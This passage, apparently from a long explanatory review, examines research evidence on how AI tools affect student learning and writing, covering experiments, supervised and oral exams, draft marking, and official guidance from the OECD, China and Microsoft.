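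Akgun and Toker's own experiment suggests that what students do after the first attempt matters more. All 89 students in their statistics course began by attempting questions with an AI that withheld solutions and asked for more detail when an answer was superficial. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of AI practice over seven weeks.

| Practice with AI | Average final test score |
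|---|---|
| Answering questions adapted to earlier answers | 78% |
| Answering a fixed set of questions, without feedback | 75% |
| Asking the AI anything about the topic | 67% |

The gap between the first and last groups was 0.92 SD. The first two groups did not clearly differ, so much of the benefit may have come from having to answer questions, which a printed quiz could also require. Everyone attempted questions at the start, so the experiment can't show how much those attempts helped.

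The size of the effect is also in doubt for two reasons. The researchers excluded students who had not followed the procedures, which may have left keener students in the more demanding groups. Students' scores on the first test didn't predict their scores on the final one, although the two were versions of the same test. This suggests the 14 multiple-choice questions may not have measured their knowledge very reliably.

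None of these experiments tested drafting an essay. The MIT result that seemed to favour writing alone before using AI came from only nine people, and the law students in the Minnesota trial did better later if they had started with AI. The evidence therefore doesn't justify a general rule about whether learners should start alone or with AI.

Writing first has a clearer advantage for authorship. A student who has written down an argument can compare it with the AI's version and see what changed. They may still be persuaded, since participants in the experiments with biased assistants shifted towards the AI's view even when they had given their opinions weeks before. But having a first draft gives them a better chance of noticing the shift.

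A teacher could have students write a rough argument in class, get AI comments on it at home, and then explain which comments they rejected. This would follow Yan and colleagues' advice to encourage students to question AI output and combine AI feedback with unaided work.

### Changing what earns marks

Students have more reason to think about an essay if they will later have to show what they learned from it. Contractor and Reyes built a model to explain their results. In the example that applies it to invented numbers, a student who delegated the essay gained 3.25 units of knowledge, compared with 5 for a student without AI. If a supervised exam doubled the value of each unit of knowledge to the student, the delegating student would put in twice the effort and gain 6.5 units, even though AI still wrote the essay.

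Real students may not respond so predictably. The Chinese pupils whom Strömberg and colleagues studied took monthly exams without AI and faced entrance exams that could decide which school or university they attended, yet many seem to have had AI do their homework. Exams may be too far away to influence how a tired pupil does homework, or pupils may believe, as the GPT Base users did, that they learn from copying answers.

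Supervised exams can at least reveal the problem. *Protecting Student Cognition in the Age of AI* (Medina, 2026) describes a case at Brown University, where economics professor Roberto Serrano's students averaged nearly 96 per cent on a take-home midterm. Serrano suspected that many had used AI, so he replaced the take-home final with a supervised exam. The average fell to under 49 per cent.

AI may explain much of that drop, but the two exams differed in other ways. The final may have been harder, and students who had expected to take it at home may have revised less. The comparison shows that the take-home marks were misleading, but it doesn't show that students will learn more if they know they will be supervised.

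Supervised writing has drawbacks, especially for an essay course. A student who has an hour to write by hand can't spend a week finding sources, discovering that the argument is wrong and starting again. Speed also matters more, which disadvantages second-language writers and students with dyslexia. Medina teaches English and special education in New York, and many of her pupils have disabilities that affect reading, writing or attention. To be fair to such pupils, an exam might need to allow extra time or a computer that checks spelling but can't draft text.

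Oral exams test whether students can explain and defend what they handed in. A teacher might ask why the student chose an example, or what would change the essay's conclusion. But ten-minute conversations with 120 students take 20 hours, before any marking. Some students who understand their essays well will speak badly because they are nervous or still learning the language. A teacher could save time by talking only to students whose work looks suspicious, but the conversation would then feel like an accusation.

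Marking drafts spreads the work over several weeks, rewards students for revising, and lets a teacher comment while the student can still change the argument. But an AI can write a rough outline and first draft as easily as a polished essay. A draft written in class is better evidence of the student's own thinking, and a short one may be enough. If a student writes a page on loyalty under supervision and then develops it at home, the teacher can compare the two versions without monitoring every keystroke.

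### Official guidance

Several official bodies and companies now advise schools to protect pupils' thinking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares education systems, addresses the problem in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. Wang Weiping (汪卫平, 2026) writes in the China Education Daily article *警惕人工智能带来“元认知懒惰”* that the OECD uses "metacognitive laziness" to mean the illusion of having mastered something after using AI as a shortcut.

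Fan and colleagues, whose experiment made the phrase "metacognitive laziness" well known, used it for students who left planning and checking to the AI. This differs from an illusion of mastery in a way that matters to teachers. Students who skip the checking may know that they haven't learned much and may need a reason to check, whereas those with an illusion of mastery need a test that shows them what they can't do.

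In 2025, China's Ministry of Education issued guidelines that bar primary pupils from using open-ended text generation on their own. Wang, an education researcher at Hangzhou Normal University, wants families and schools to go further. He proposes that younger children use AI only with a parent and never for timed writing, diaries or planning an essay. He would not let older pupils use it for creative writing homework. He also wants schools to give more marks for reasoning and original ideas, and to add oral tests, discussions and presentations of drafts.

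Wang's article shows why such rules appeal to people. He cites a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center in which more than 60 per cent of Chinese schoolchildren used AI, over 70 per cent of them for help with homework. But he treats the MIT brain recordings as direct evidence that AI weakens thinking, and they are too ambiguous to show that.

None of the six steering experiments included primary pupils or tested an age limit. A ban for young children, like the one in New York City, is therefore mainly a precaution. It may still be sensible, since children probably lose little by waiting a few years to use a chatbot and could lose more by never practising how to plan an essay. Schools would find a ban harder to enforce at home, where pupils do much of their writing.

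Microsoft (2025), which sells AI tools to schools, concludes a review of the evidence with four guidelines:

- don't introduce AI before students have mastered the basics of a subject
- teach them what AI can and can't do
- use it to supplement ordinary teaching
- design tools that keep students engaged, for example by limiting copying and pasting

The third fits the results from Sierra Leone, where teachers used AI as part of their lessons. The first is more doubtful as a general rule. Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied 69 children aged 10 to 17 who were new to programming, and gave some of them an AI code generator. After ten sessions, the children who had used it did about as well without it as those who had not.

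Limits on copying have also not been shown to improve learning. Lehmann and colleagues ran two experiments in which German university students practised Python with or without ChatGPT. In one, the software accidentally restricted copying and pasting. ChatGPT users scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the comparison group in that experiment and 0.42 higher in the other, though either gain could be due to chance. The restriction may have prevented some thoughtless copying but also made it harder for students to ask about their own code.
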